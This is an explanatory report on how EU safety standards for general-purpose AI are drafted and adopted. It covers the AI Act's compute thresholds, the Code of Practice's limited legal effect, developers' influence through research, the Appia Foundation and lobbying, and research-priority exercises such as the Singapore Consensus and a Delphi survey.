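# How research processes set safety standards for general-purpose AI

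## What safety standards for general-purpose AI are and how they are made

Safety standards for general-purpose AI are written requirements for how companies should test their most capable models, document them and limit the harm they can do. In the European Union, these requirements supplement the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act states companies' duties in general terms. For example, it requires a company whose model carries the largest risks to "assess and mitigate" them, but does not specify which tests to run or which results should cause concern. Codes of practice and technical standards provide these details.

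The European Commission proposed the law in 2021 to regulate particular uses of AI according to their risk. The Council and the European Parliament then added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). This probably explains why the articles on standards are in the chapter on "high-risk" systems, such as AI for hiring, credit assessment or medical devices, and cover general-purpose models only by cross-reference.

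### Which models the rules cover

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" (reprinted in Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*). The Act calls a developer that places such a model on the market a "provider".

There is no unit for measuring generality, so the European Commission uses training compute as a proxy. The *General FAQ* on its guidelines for general-purpose AI models gives an indicative criterion that a model was trained with more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset takes about that much compute. Because the criterion is only indicative, a model above the compute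 threshold may be too narrow to count, and one below it may still be general enough. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

Some of these models also carry systemic risk. The European Commission explained the term in an early question-and-answer document as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from others with an equivalent impact. The standard for comparison therefore changes as the most advanced models improve. Under *Article 51*, in the AI Act Service Desk's consolidated text, a model falls into this category if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its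 training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the indicative figure for generality.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. In the notification, it can contest the extra duties by arguing that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when the developer is told of the decision, but if the Commission rejects it, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold. Compute is a rough guide to capability and becomes less reliable as algorithms improve, so Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), drawing on an internal note seen by the news service MLex, reports that a review of the threshold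 was on the Commission's list for that year, while work on the criteria for systemic risk had moved down the list.

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Documentation duties are lighter for open-source models that carry no systemic risk. *Article 55*, which activeMind.legal reproduces, adds duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it fail), assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The evaluations must follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but Article 55 doesn't name any such protocol or give a figure for how much risk is acceptable.

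### The documents and their legal effect

A developer's own safety framework states which risks the developer tests for and what it does when a result passes a threshold. The developer writes the framework and can change it. The framework has no special standing under the Act on its own, but the Code of Practice gives it some, because developers who sign the safety chapter must keep a framework and include certain things in it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the framework must state who in the company holds each of four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance.

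A code of practice is a voluntary text that applies across companies. Under *Article 56*, the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, encourages and helps people to draw up codes. Independent experts prepared the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which came out on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes its three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models, and the safety and security chapter is for the few whose models carry systemic risk. Companies can sign individual chapters. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

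The European Commission's *General FAQ* on standards describes the longer process for making a harmonised standard. The Commission first sends a formal request to the European standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. For AI, CEN and CENELEC work through a joint committee called JTC 21, where experts from industry, academia and society write the text. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft. After publication, the Commission checks the standard against the Act and, if it passes, cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which gives the standard its special legal effect.

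Companies can also agree on an industry specification among themselves, without a request from the Commission or a citation at the end. Legally, even a technically excellent specification of this kind is just one more piece of evidence that a developer can put before the Commission. A formal international standard has no greater legal weight by itself. The goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on managing AI within an organisation, do not match those of the quality management system in the Act, so the Commission asked for a new European standard.

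The Commission can also write its own requirements, called "common specifications". *Article 41*, in the AI Act Service Desk's text, allows this only as a fallback. The Commission must first have requested a harmonised standard, and the standards organisations must have declined, missed the deadline, or produced something that does not meet the request or deals poorly with fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable standard in the Official Journal or about to appear there. A developer that does not follow the common specifications must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. Once the Official Journal cites a harmonised standard on the same duties, the Commission must repeal the specifications.

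Article 56 contains another fallback with a confusingly similar name. If a code is late, or the AI Office finds it inadequate, the Commission may issue "common rules" for the duties on general-purpose models. It can do so without first making a request to the standards organisations, and Article 56 gives these rules no presumption of conformity.

### Why the Code is not a safe harbour

Under the presumption of conformity, a developer that follows a cited harmonised standard counts as compliant, and the authorities must show otherwise. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* limits the presumption to standards with a reference in the Official Journal and to the duties that each standard covers. A developer that followed a standard on documentation, for example, would gain no presumption that its testing was adequate.

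The Code has less legal effect than a harmonised standard, though commentators often confuse the two. Under Article 53, in the AI Act Service Desk's text, developers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published", but only harmonised standards give them a presumption of conformity. Article 55(2) sets the same rules for models with systemic risk. A developer that follows neither a code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

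The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of July 2026 known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, settled any remaining doubt about the legal force of codes. Recital 41 states that they have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Because formal approval made little legal difference, the regulation also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act. The Commission instead assesses whether a code covers the duties, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the European Artificial Intelligence Board, and publishes the assessment.

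The drafting is untidy in places. The recital cites Article 54(2), apparently in error for Article 55(2), and Article 53 still refers to an "approved" code although the approval procedure no longer exists. The Commission's FAQ on standards is also slightly inaccurate in calling the presumption "unique to harmonised standards", because Article 41 gives common specifications the same effect.

The Commission promises companies that sign the Code a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other ways of showing compliance would bring. It can still conclude that a test in the Code missed a real danger and ask for more, without first having to rebut a presumption that the company complies. Developers would prefer a text that settles the matter once they have followed it. The argument against such a presumption is that, given the state of the science, a test may later turn out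 to measure the wrong thing. A presumption would then protect every company that had passed the test until somebody rebutted it or changed the standard.

### From a research question to a rule

Research leads to a requirement in six stages: choosing questions, measuring, judging the evidence, drafting, adoption and revision. One question that can be followed through all six is how much measured help a model must give a novice in biology before its developer should be required to add safeguards. The concern is that a model could guide an untrained person through the laboratory work for a dangerous pathogen.

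Asking whether a model helps novices with biology already involves choices. A model might help a trained biologist more, and the next danger might lie in cyberattacks instead. The question also needs a point of comparison, since "help" could mean help beyond a textbook or beyond an internet search. Public bodies set the broad topics. Article 56 lists the type, nature and sources of systemic risks among the matters for a code, and the Commission's request similarly sets the topics for a standard. Turning these topics into something a laboratory can test takes technical expertise, and whoever has it has considerable influence over the answer.

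The next step is measurement, here through an uplift study, an experiment that tests how much a model improves people's performance at a dangerous task. Suppose a laboratory recruits 100 novices and gives them a harmless task that stands in for the real one. Fifty can use only the internet, and 10 of them succeed. The other fifty can also use the model, and 15 succeed. The uplift is 10 percentage points, from 20% to 30%, which is a relative increase of 50%. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) runs from about −7 to +27 points. Narrowing it to 5 points either side would take about 570 people per group. The result also depends on elicitation, which is the testers' effort to get the best performance out of the model, and on whether the developer lets them use a version that does not refuse dangerous requests.

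The trial could rule out neither zero effect nor a more than doubled success rate. Two readers can both understand this result correctly and still disagree about whether it is enough to act on, because they disagree about who should bear the uncertainty. They may also disagree about how well success at the stand-in task predicts success at the real one.

Such disagreements carry over into the wording of a standard. Suppose the drafters set the threshold at 15 points. If the clause requires safeguards "when measured uplift exceeds 15 points", the developer in this example does not have to act. If it requires them "unless the developer shows that uplift is below 15 points", the same trial result means the developer must act, because the interval reaches 27. The figure of 15 is a judgement about acceptable risk, which no experiment can supply. A larger trial would only show more precisely whether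 a model is above or below it.

The clause's legal effect depends on where it is adopted. In a company's safety framework, it is a promise that the company can revise. In the Code, it becomes a way to demonstrate compliance once the Commission has found the Code adequate and the developer has signed it. In a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal, it would give a presumption of conformity. In each case, questions about the clause's meaning can remain after adoption. In October 2026, fifteen months after the Code was published, the European Commission published a report on how to interpret the Code's rules for allocating responsibility. The report contains legal analysis, practice from other safety-critical industries and a checklist.

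The clause will need revision as models and the comparison group change. A newer model may help novices more. If capable AI also becomes part of ordinary internet search, novices in both groups will become more able to do harm, even as the measured gap between them shrinks. Results could then fall further below a 15-point threshold each year while the danger grows. Article 56 has the AI Office encourage the review and adaptation of codes "as appropriate", in particular as standards emerge, but sets no interval for doing so.

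### The position in late 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The AI Office promised that for the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties, including through fines, since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

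The Omnibus left this timetable unchanged, as Mondaq, a publisher of legal commentary, pointed out, so the duties for general-purpose AI went ahead without standards. It did postpone the duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those inside regulated products, and legislators gave the late arrival of standards as one reason. Some of the enforcement procedure was still in draft when Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* appeared. The draft covers how the Commission would get access to a model to evaluate it, how it would select independent experts, and what safeguards developers would have in proceedings over fines.

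The Code is in use, and in April 2026 the Commission listed 28 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta was not on the list.

The European Commission has requested standards in ten areas, from risk management and data quality to cybersecurity, all for high-risk systems. Its 2025 request to CEN and CENELEC, which continues one from 2023, also focuses on these systems. The first result is EN 18286, a quality management standard that CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presented as the first in support of the Act. The tracking service Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its application as a harmonised standard to 14 October, after the Official Journal published the Commission's decision.

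Those three months point to an unresolved problem for general-purpose models. Developers may rely on the Code "until a harmonised standard is published", but the presumption of conformity starts only when the standard is cited. On a strict reading, developers could lose the option of relying on the Code before the new standard gives them that presumption.

That problem is some way off. Article 40 tells the Commission to request standards on the duties for general-purpose models "as applicable", and the Commission has chosen to wait. Luca Bertuzzi (2025) reported for MLex in November 2025 that it wanted to test the Code in practice first, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. The Omnibus added an instruction to request standards, but only for the requirements on high-risk systems. Public sources show no request on general-purpose models as of late October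 2026. Without one, the Commission cannot adopt common specifications for these models either, so their developers cannot yet obtain a presumption of conformity with their duties. They can follow the Code or try to persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

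## How developers come to set the agenda

Whether a developer follows the Code or defends its own methods, the Commission has to compare the developer's testing with some idea of good testing, and much of that idea comes from developers. They control the models, employ or fund many of the people who study them, and have started to found organisations that write specifications. Some of this influence is useful, because nobody else knows the models as well. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) , counts industry influence as "regulatory capture" only when it produces a policy that goes against the public interest. This definition excludes good rules that companies asked for, as well as bad rules that no company sought.

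Most of this influence happens in private, so Wei and colleagues interviewed people who work close to it. Wei held 17 interviews about US policy on general-purpose AI in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with researchers and ten with people at civil society organisations, including four in Europe. He showed the interviewees a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems, measures and solutions policymakers consider, came up in 15 interviews. Lobbying and other direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academia in 10 and control of information in 9.

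These counts reflect interviewees' opinions, and the list may have prompted some answers. The team did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured US policy. They worried more about weak or absent rules than about strict rules that keep competitors out, a concern raised in only three interviews.

### Access to models and test results

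To study a model, researchers need access to it, enough computing power to run it and, for many questions, records of how people use it. Developers decide who gets these. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists four kinds of data that only the companies have: logs of users' conversations, reports of safety incidents, internal test results, and the data and methods used in fine-tuning (later training that adjusts a model's behaviour). Outside researchers rely on press reports of incidents and a few public collections of chats. They can test whether a model refuses a dangerous request, for example, but cannot find out how often real users get past the refusal.

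This limits what a standard can cover. Drafters who wanted to cap the rate of such failures would have only the figures that companies chose to supply. Wei and colleagues heard that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, at a time when other developers still released such information. They also heard the complaint that companies pick out examples of responsible use to suggest that regulation is unnecessary. Both accounts describe ways a company can control information, but neither links that control to a particular weak rule.

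Computing power has a similar effect. Universities rarely have enough of it to study large models, so academics work with companies that do. One interviewee said that this favours research useful to the owner of the computers over purely exploratory work.

### Researchers and what they publish

Companies also fund university laboratories, endow professorships, pay for time off teaching and invite academics onto advisory boards. One of Wei's interviewees recalled asking a small group at a conference on fairness in computing, all of them very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind. A large share had. This is only an anecdote, but the interviews also suggest how funding can matter without changing anyone's mind. A company can support researchers who already agree with it, and those researchers then produce more work and get more attention. A conflict-of-interest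 declaration would reveal the funding, but it would not show which equally honest researchers went without it.

Strauss and colleagues compared the generative AI research that companies and universities publish. They collected 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, including Stanford and MIT. With the help of an OpenAI model, they classified 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. For most of the analysis, they split each paper by its authors' affiliations, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. The table gives the main results, counted this way.

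| Measure | Five companies | Six universities |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on generative AI | 1,527 | 3,578 |
| Citations of those papers | 119,845 | 78,858 |
| Citations per paper | 78 | 22 |
| Share of papers on safety and reliability | 16% | 12% |
| Share of papers on selected high-risk areas | 4% | 6% |
| Papers on misinformation | 8 | 53 |
| Papers on persuasion, flattery of users and similar behaviour | 6 | 16 |

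The universities published more than twice as many papers as the companies, but other researchers cited the companies' work far more. Google DeepMind had more citations than the top four universities combined. Citations measure attention from researchers rather than influence on rules, but drafters looking for an established test are likely to find company work first. The companies' safety research concentrates on adjusting and testing models before release.

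The high-risk areas include medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, factual errors and copyright. Strauss and colleagues conclude that corporate laboratories "severely neglect" the risks of models in use. Their figures support a more modest conclusion, because universities, which have no products to protect, did little better than the companies (6% against 4%). A lack of data may limit academics in this area, since the companies hold the records of how their models are used. The companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety in general.

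The method has gaps too. Strauss and colleagues searched only titles and abstracts for keywords, and they excluded system cards, the reports that companies publish alongside new models. Some of those reports discuss persuasion, so the count misses part of what companies disclose. An OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations also seems to be missing, which would understate the companies' lead in citations. The data end in March 2025, well before the Code came out.

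A company can also publish less. The number of papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues point to press reports that the company was holding back research for competitive reasons, but they also note its shift from pure research to building the Gemini models. Either way, drafters can't use unpublished results. If reassuring results are published more often than worrying ones, the published evidence will be too optimistic even when every paper is accurate.

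### Company practice as the "state of the art"

Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect "the state of the art". In a field this young, that largely means whatever the leading developers do, so a company that publishes its procedure early gives drafters something to copy. Wei's interviewees mentioned Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which was an early safety framework, and the voluntary AI commitments that the White House announced the same year. Some worried that announcements like these in effect set the agenda for regulation. The Code's safety chapter now requires a safety framework, which developers were already writing. The order of events suggests that the drafters copied the format from developers, but they may also have picked it because it works.

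A former congressional staffer explained to Wei why large companies might welcome this. If the law requires what they already do, they avoid new costs, while their competitors have to catch up. The public may still gain if the leading company's practice is good. But a rule that follows the state of the art won't require practices that no company has adopted, which may include systematically measuring harm after release.

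Companies influence the choice of measures in the same way. One interviewee complained that companies treat demographic diversity in generated text and images as the main test of AI ethics, when it covers only a small part of the problems. Another compared debating developers on technical details to arguing with the military about its own statistics, because the military knows the numbers better and can always produce more. Civil society groups that have a view on acceptable risk but no laboratory tend to drop out of these discussions.

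### The Appia Foundation

Developers have also founded their own organisations. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body concerned with the safety of the most advanced models. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the Forum among the company's contributions to standards and the research that precedes them, along with the international standards committee on AI and a consortium led by the US government's standards agency. A company with people in all three bodies can propose the same practice in each.

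The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects, launched the newest of these bodies, the Appia Foundation, on 17 June 2026. Its 13 founding members are OpenAI, Google and Microsoft; the chip designer Arm; the industrial and telecoms companies Siemens, Schneider Electric, Omron, Mitsubishi Electric and Ericsson; the payments company Mastercard; the insurer Armilla AI; and Nemko and Naaia, which help to assess AI systems. They say they aim to turn general standards into criteria that an assessor can check, and to publish those criteria free of charge. One set of specifications will cover what companies must do, and another how to assess whether they have done it.

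A central idea in Appia's scheme is "evidence pass-through", in which a model's developer would demonstrate that the model meets the criteria, and companies building on it could rely on that evidence. Clubic's *Comment la fondation Appia (ARM, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft...) compte imposer ses règles* gives the example of a recruitment tool. One company develops the language model, a second adapts it to assess candidates and a third connects it to an employer's systems. The second and third companies would not have to repeat the developer's tests, which they may be unable to run. But a weak criterion for the model would affect every product built on it.

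Members of the Appia Foundation write the specifications in working groups open to all members. The foundation says general members influence the direction of all the work, and contributing members take part in the workstreams they choose. A steering committee will decide whether Appia develops or owns assessment schemes. No organisation from academia, government or civil society was among the founders. The foundation plans to bring these groups in through an advisory board, which, as described, would advise on specifications that companies write.

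Appia tells prospective members on its website that joining early is a chance to influence the criteria "while they are still taking form". Nemko Digital (2026), part of a founding member that tests and certifies products, expects that what members write in the coming months will shape assessment for years. Its timetable put the release of detailed specifications in August 2026, two months after the launch. Unless the advisory board was meeting by then, its members would have started with a text that companies had already drafted.

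OpenAI joined Appia to help "translate emerging frontier AI practices into open specifications", that is, to turn what leading developers do into a text that others follow. This aim connects Appia with the previous route. Other members have different interests. Armilla AI wants evidence that lets insurers price AI risk, and Nemko sells assessments. OPAQUE (2026), a security company that joined in July, wants to contribute its work on verifying how AI systems behave.

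Of the thirteen founders, only Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are major developers of general-purpose models, so Clubic oversimplifies a little when it describes the founders as thirteen giants writing the rules they will have to follow. An insurer or an industrial buyer has good reason to want rigorous evidence from those developers. However, the founders are mostly concerned with products they buy, insure or sell, and none of them represents people who never use a model but could suffer if someone misused it to make a pathogen.

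Appia states that meeting its specifications is "a technical result, not a legal status", which fits the position of industry specifications under the AI Act. Its specifications could still affect the law. Clubic reports that one workstream has dealt with the AI Act from the start, and Appia expects that other bodies may adopt some of its specifications as formal standards. If the Commission requests standards for general-purpose models, a committee that already has Appia's text may well start from it. Appia is too new for anyone to have traced one of its criteria into a law.

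### Lobbying and public comments

Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of US lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% from 2022 to 2023, with industry organisations hiring 85% of them. Senior members of the European Commission held 77% of their registered meetings on AI in 2023 with industry. These figures measure access but don't show what companies gained from it. The interviewees said companies tried to widen the AI Act's exemption for open-source models and raise its compute thresholds so that fewer models would count as advanced. Two of them mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the French developer Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements.

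In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues take a harsher view than most of Wei's interviewees and accuse governments of complicity. According to the University of Edinburgh's summary, *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, the most common arguments were that regulation stifles innovation and is red tape. The study also found lobbying, political donations and former policymakers taking jobs with AI companies.

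One theory of capture is that companies flood regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this theory on 2,664 written comments that organisations and individuals sent to US federal agencies in 40 consultations on AI. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society, government bodies and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses. Universities cited research papers about eight times as often as businesses did.

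So businesses did not dominate these consultations by citing evidence. They may not need to, because they have other ways to reach policymakers, as Tran and colleagues acknowledge. The count also records who cited a paper rather than who wrote it. A university that cites an OpenAI paper adds to the universities' total, and the comparison by Strauss and colleagues suggests this could happen often.

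In the paper's table, self-citations make up 40% of the research that universities cited and 16% of the research that businesses cited. This contradicts the claim in the paper's discussion section that business commenters refer to their own research most often. But 64% of the businesses' self-citations were to preprints, papers that had not yet gone through peer review, compared with 39% for universities.

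### The case for letting developers lead

Developers can make a strong case for leading this work. They have tested their own models more than anyone else, and they know the details needed to interpret a result, such as how much elicitation it took. An outsider could easily design a test that a model passes only because the tester used the model badly. Wei and colleagues themselves consider industry participation unavoidable and often desirable, because regulators need the industry's expertise.

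Developers also know what is feasible. A developer can say how long an uplift study with over a thousand novices would take and whether the model would still be its newest when the study ended. Companies can also move faster, since they can start drafting at once, while the Commission has yet to request formal standards for general-purpose models.

Developers' willingness to comply also matters because signing the Code is voluntary. A strict text that they reject might protect the public less than a moderate one that they sign and carry out. Companies that refuse to sign would each argue for their own methods, and the results would be harder to compare.

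These are good reasons to rely on developers for information, but much weaker reasons to let them choose the questions or set the limits. As the earlier uplift example showed, a limit is a judgement about acceptable risk. Developers have no special knowledge of how much risk society should accept, and they gain commercially from looser limits. Their expertise also doesn't settle which dangers to study first.

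When a developer says a safety measure is "not feasible", it may be relying on information, such as a cost estimate, or on a limit, such as a release date it doesn't want to delay. Only someone who sees the calculation can tell which. The argument from speed supports asking companies for early drafts, but a public body could choose the questions those drafts answer. Outsiders with access can also acquire some of the developers' knowledge. OpenAI reports that work by US and British government testers on its models led to concrete improvements.

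The argument about whether developers will comply with a limit is the hardest to answer, because it depends on their bargaining power. A developer that can refuse to take part can influence the limit whether or not it is right about the risk. Developers have less of this power now that the Commission can impose fines, but they can still decline to sign the Code.

In practice, supplying information is hard to separate from choosing questions. If no company shares its usage records, nobody can set a well-founded limit on harm after a model's release, even with full authority to do so. Somebody other than the developer therefore has to be able to demand the information. Strauss and colleagues propose a system modelled on how financial trades are reported. Verified academics would see limited samples of usage records, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators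 could compel disclosure. Companies and researchers would get some legal protection in return. Strauss and colleagues expect the extra cost to be minimal because companies already collect the data, but they have not tested the system.

Wei and colleagues suggest involving people from outside industry before anyone drafts a proposal, while the questions are still being chosen. Appia has instead started with companies, and an advisory board is to follow.

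### The dispute over an antitrust waiver

The difference between sharing information and setting limits is also central to a recent dispute over competition law. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He wrote that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between competitors, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

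Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, takes the request to cover joint limits on the pace of development, while PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes it as protection for jointly developing safety standards. Companies that warn each other about a dangerous capability can still each decide how to respond. If they agree on a limit, they make that decision together and may choose a limit that suits the companies already in the lead.

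Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, responded on 15 September. Giving his personal opinion and without naming Anthropic, he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He argued that the regulation would protect incumbents by creating barriers to entry, and that asking for an exemption as well was further reason for suspicion. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules under an antitrust waiver. Cohere competes with those companies, so Gomez also has a stake in the matter.

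*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives some reasons to doubt Ferguson's suspicion. It argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules to shut out competitors, and that professions threatened by AI, such as law and medicine, might also try to sway a central regulator. But it adds that large technology companies have often turned existing regulation to their advantage.

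It is also unclear whether the companies need a waiver. Antitrust experts pointed out that existing legal doctrines allow some coordination to prevent catastrophes, and that US authorities have previously allowed companies to share cybersecurity information. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said his company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* cites a report that the three were also working on an industry standards body. If that body goes ahead with only those members, it will represent much narrower interests than Appia does.

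Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would require a waiver and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's reply that his company would not wait for one.

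AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The article also reports that the Trump administration opposes the exemption. On 7 October, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse and proposed a different structure for safety talks.

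## Choosing research questions together and summing up the findings

If developers settle safety questions among themselves, they also choose which questions to discuss. Before anyone drafts a rule in a process that includes other people, the participants have to agree which questions need answers and establish what researchers already know about them. Scientists, governments and developers have tried to do both for general-purpose AI, in separate projects that involve many of the same people.

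### The Singapore Consensus

One attempt to agree on research questions came out of a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025, attended by more than 100 people from 11 countries. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) began as a draft by a committee of eight researchers from universities and research institutes. The committee drew on the International AI Safety Report, a summary of the science, discussed below, and on 13 existing research agendas, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone at the conference received the draft, which was then revised several times in response to written and spoken comments.

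Contributors included employees of those three companies and of Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Others came from government testing institutes in Britain, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, the EU's AI Office, and Chinese universities and civil society groups. Developers therefore had a say in the agenda, but academics and Singaporean officials coordinated the writing.

The document sorts technical research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. Its topics include how to set risk thresholds and how to turn findings into test protocols that different organisations can share, which is close to what people drafting a standard need.

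The conference did not settle which of these topics should come first. The published account of the process mentions comments and revisions but no vote or scoring, and adding a topic to a list is easier than persuading its supporters to drop it. The conference also left out policy research, such as studies of whether a given rule changes what companies do.

A second conference, on 18 and 19 May 2026, updated the list with participants from 13 countries. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) added a fourth area, on preparing society for failures and misuse, and grouped the most urgent topics by policy area. Under biological security, for example, they call for uplift studies and practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. But they concede that "not all contributors agree" on how to prioritise the topics, so funders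 would still have to choose among them.

The 14 members of the 2026 steering committee included Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own safety body. One seat does not give developers control of the list, and the search for broad agreement may influence it more, because it favours topics that nobody objects to. Both editions highlight "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that competitors can share with little harm to themselves. However, the 2026 list also includes tools that would let outside authorities see how companies use their most capable models internally, which developers might well resist.

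Bengio and colleagues also doubt that a lack of research is the main obstacle to managing the risks. They point out that researchers had known for years how to prevent some prominent incidents of the past year, but market incentives were too weak to make companies do it. A better list of research questions won't help with those cases.

### Ranking with a Delphi survey

The Delphi method can produce the ranking that the Singapore conferences did not. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed it in the 1950s to combine expert opinions without a meeting, where senior or talkative people can dominate. Experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds, and between rounds they see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons.

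Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used it to rank 24 risks from AI. They ranked risks rather than research questions, but the steps would be much the same for either:

1. The organisers fix the list of items and define each one. Saeri and colleagues took theirs from a database that combines 74 earlier lists of AI risks.
2. They recruit a panel. This one had 272 experts from 37 countries, each with at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions.
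3. In the first round, the experts rate the items and can give reasons. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.
4. The organisers send back charts of the ratings along with the anonymous reasons, and the experts can revise their answers. Saeri and colleagues did this twice, in October and November 2025.
5. The organisers apply a rule for what counts as consensus.

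For ratings on a five-point scale, such as how responsible developers are for a risk, consensus required at least 90% of the answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to be exactly on it. Suppose 50 experts use this scale to rate the urgency of a research question. Four choose 2, eight choose 3, 31 choose 4 and seven choose 5. The median is 4, with 62% of the answers on it and 92% within one point, so there is consensus. If two people move from 4 to 2, the shares fall to 58% and 88%, and there is no longer consensus. If a report says only whether experts reached consensus, readers can't tell how close the result was.

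The ranking is also less clear than it looks, because the top scores were close and the order depended on the question. Dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks tied for first with an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, while false information came fifth with 3.44. Overreliance on AI ranked twentieth by severity but eighth when the experts picked the three risks that worried them most.

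The findings also depend on how "catastrophic" is defined. Here it meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The organisers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test because some risks already cause that much damage each year. On the final scale, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if nobody took further measures. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks above or below 10%.

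The results may also depend on who answers. Nearly four-fifths of the panel came from Europe or North America. Some experts had nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. In earlier studies, specialists gave extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records did. Fifty-eight of the 272 experts did not complete all three rounds. If people who disagree with the majority are more likely to leave, agreement will rise even if no one changes their mind. Anonymity protects junior members, but it also prevents readers from comparing experts' ratings with their employers' interests.

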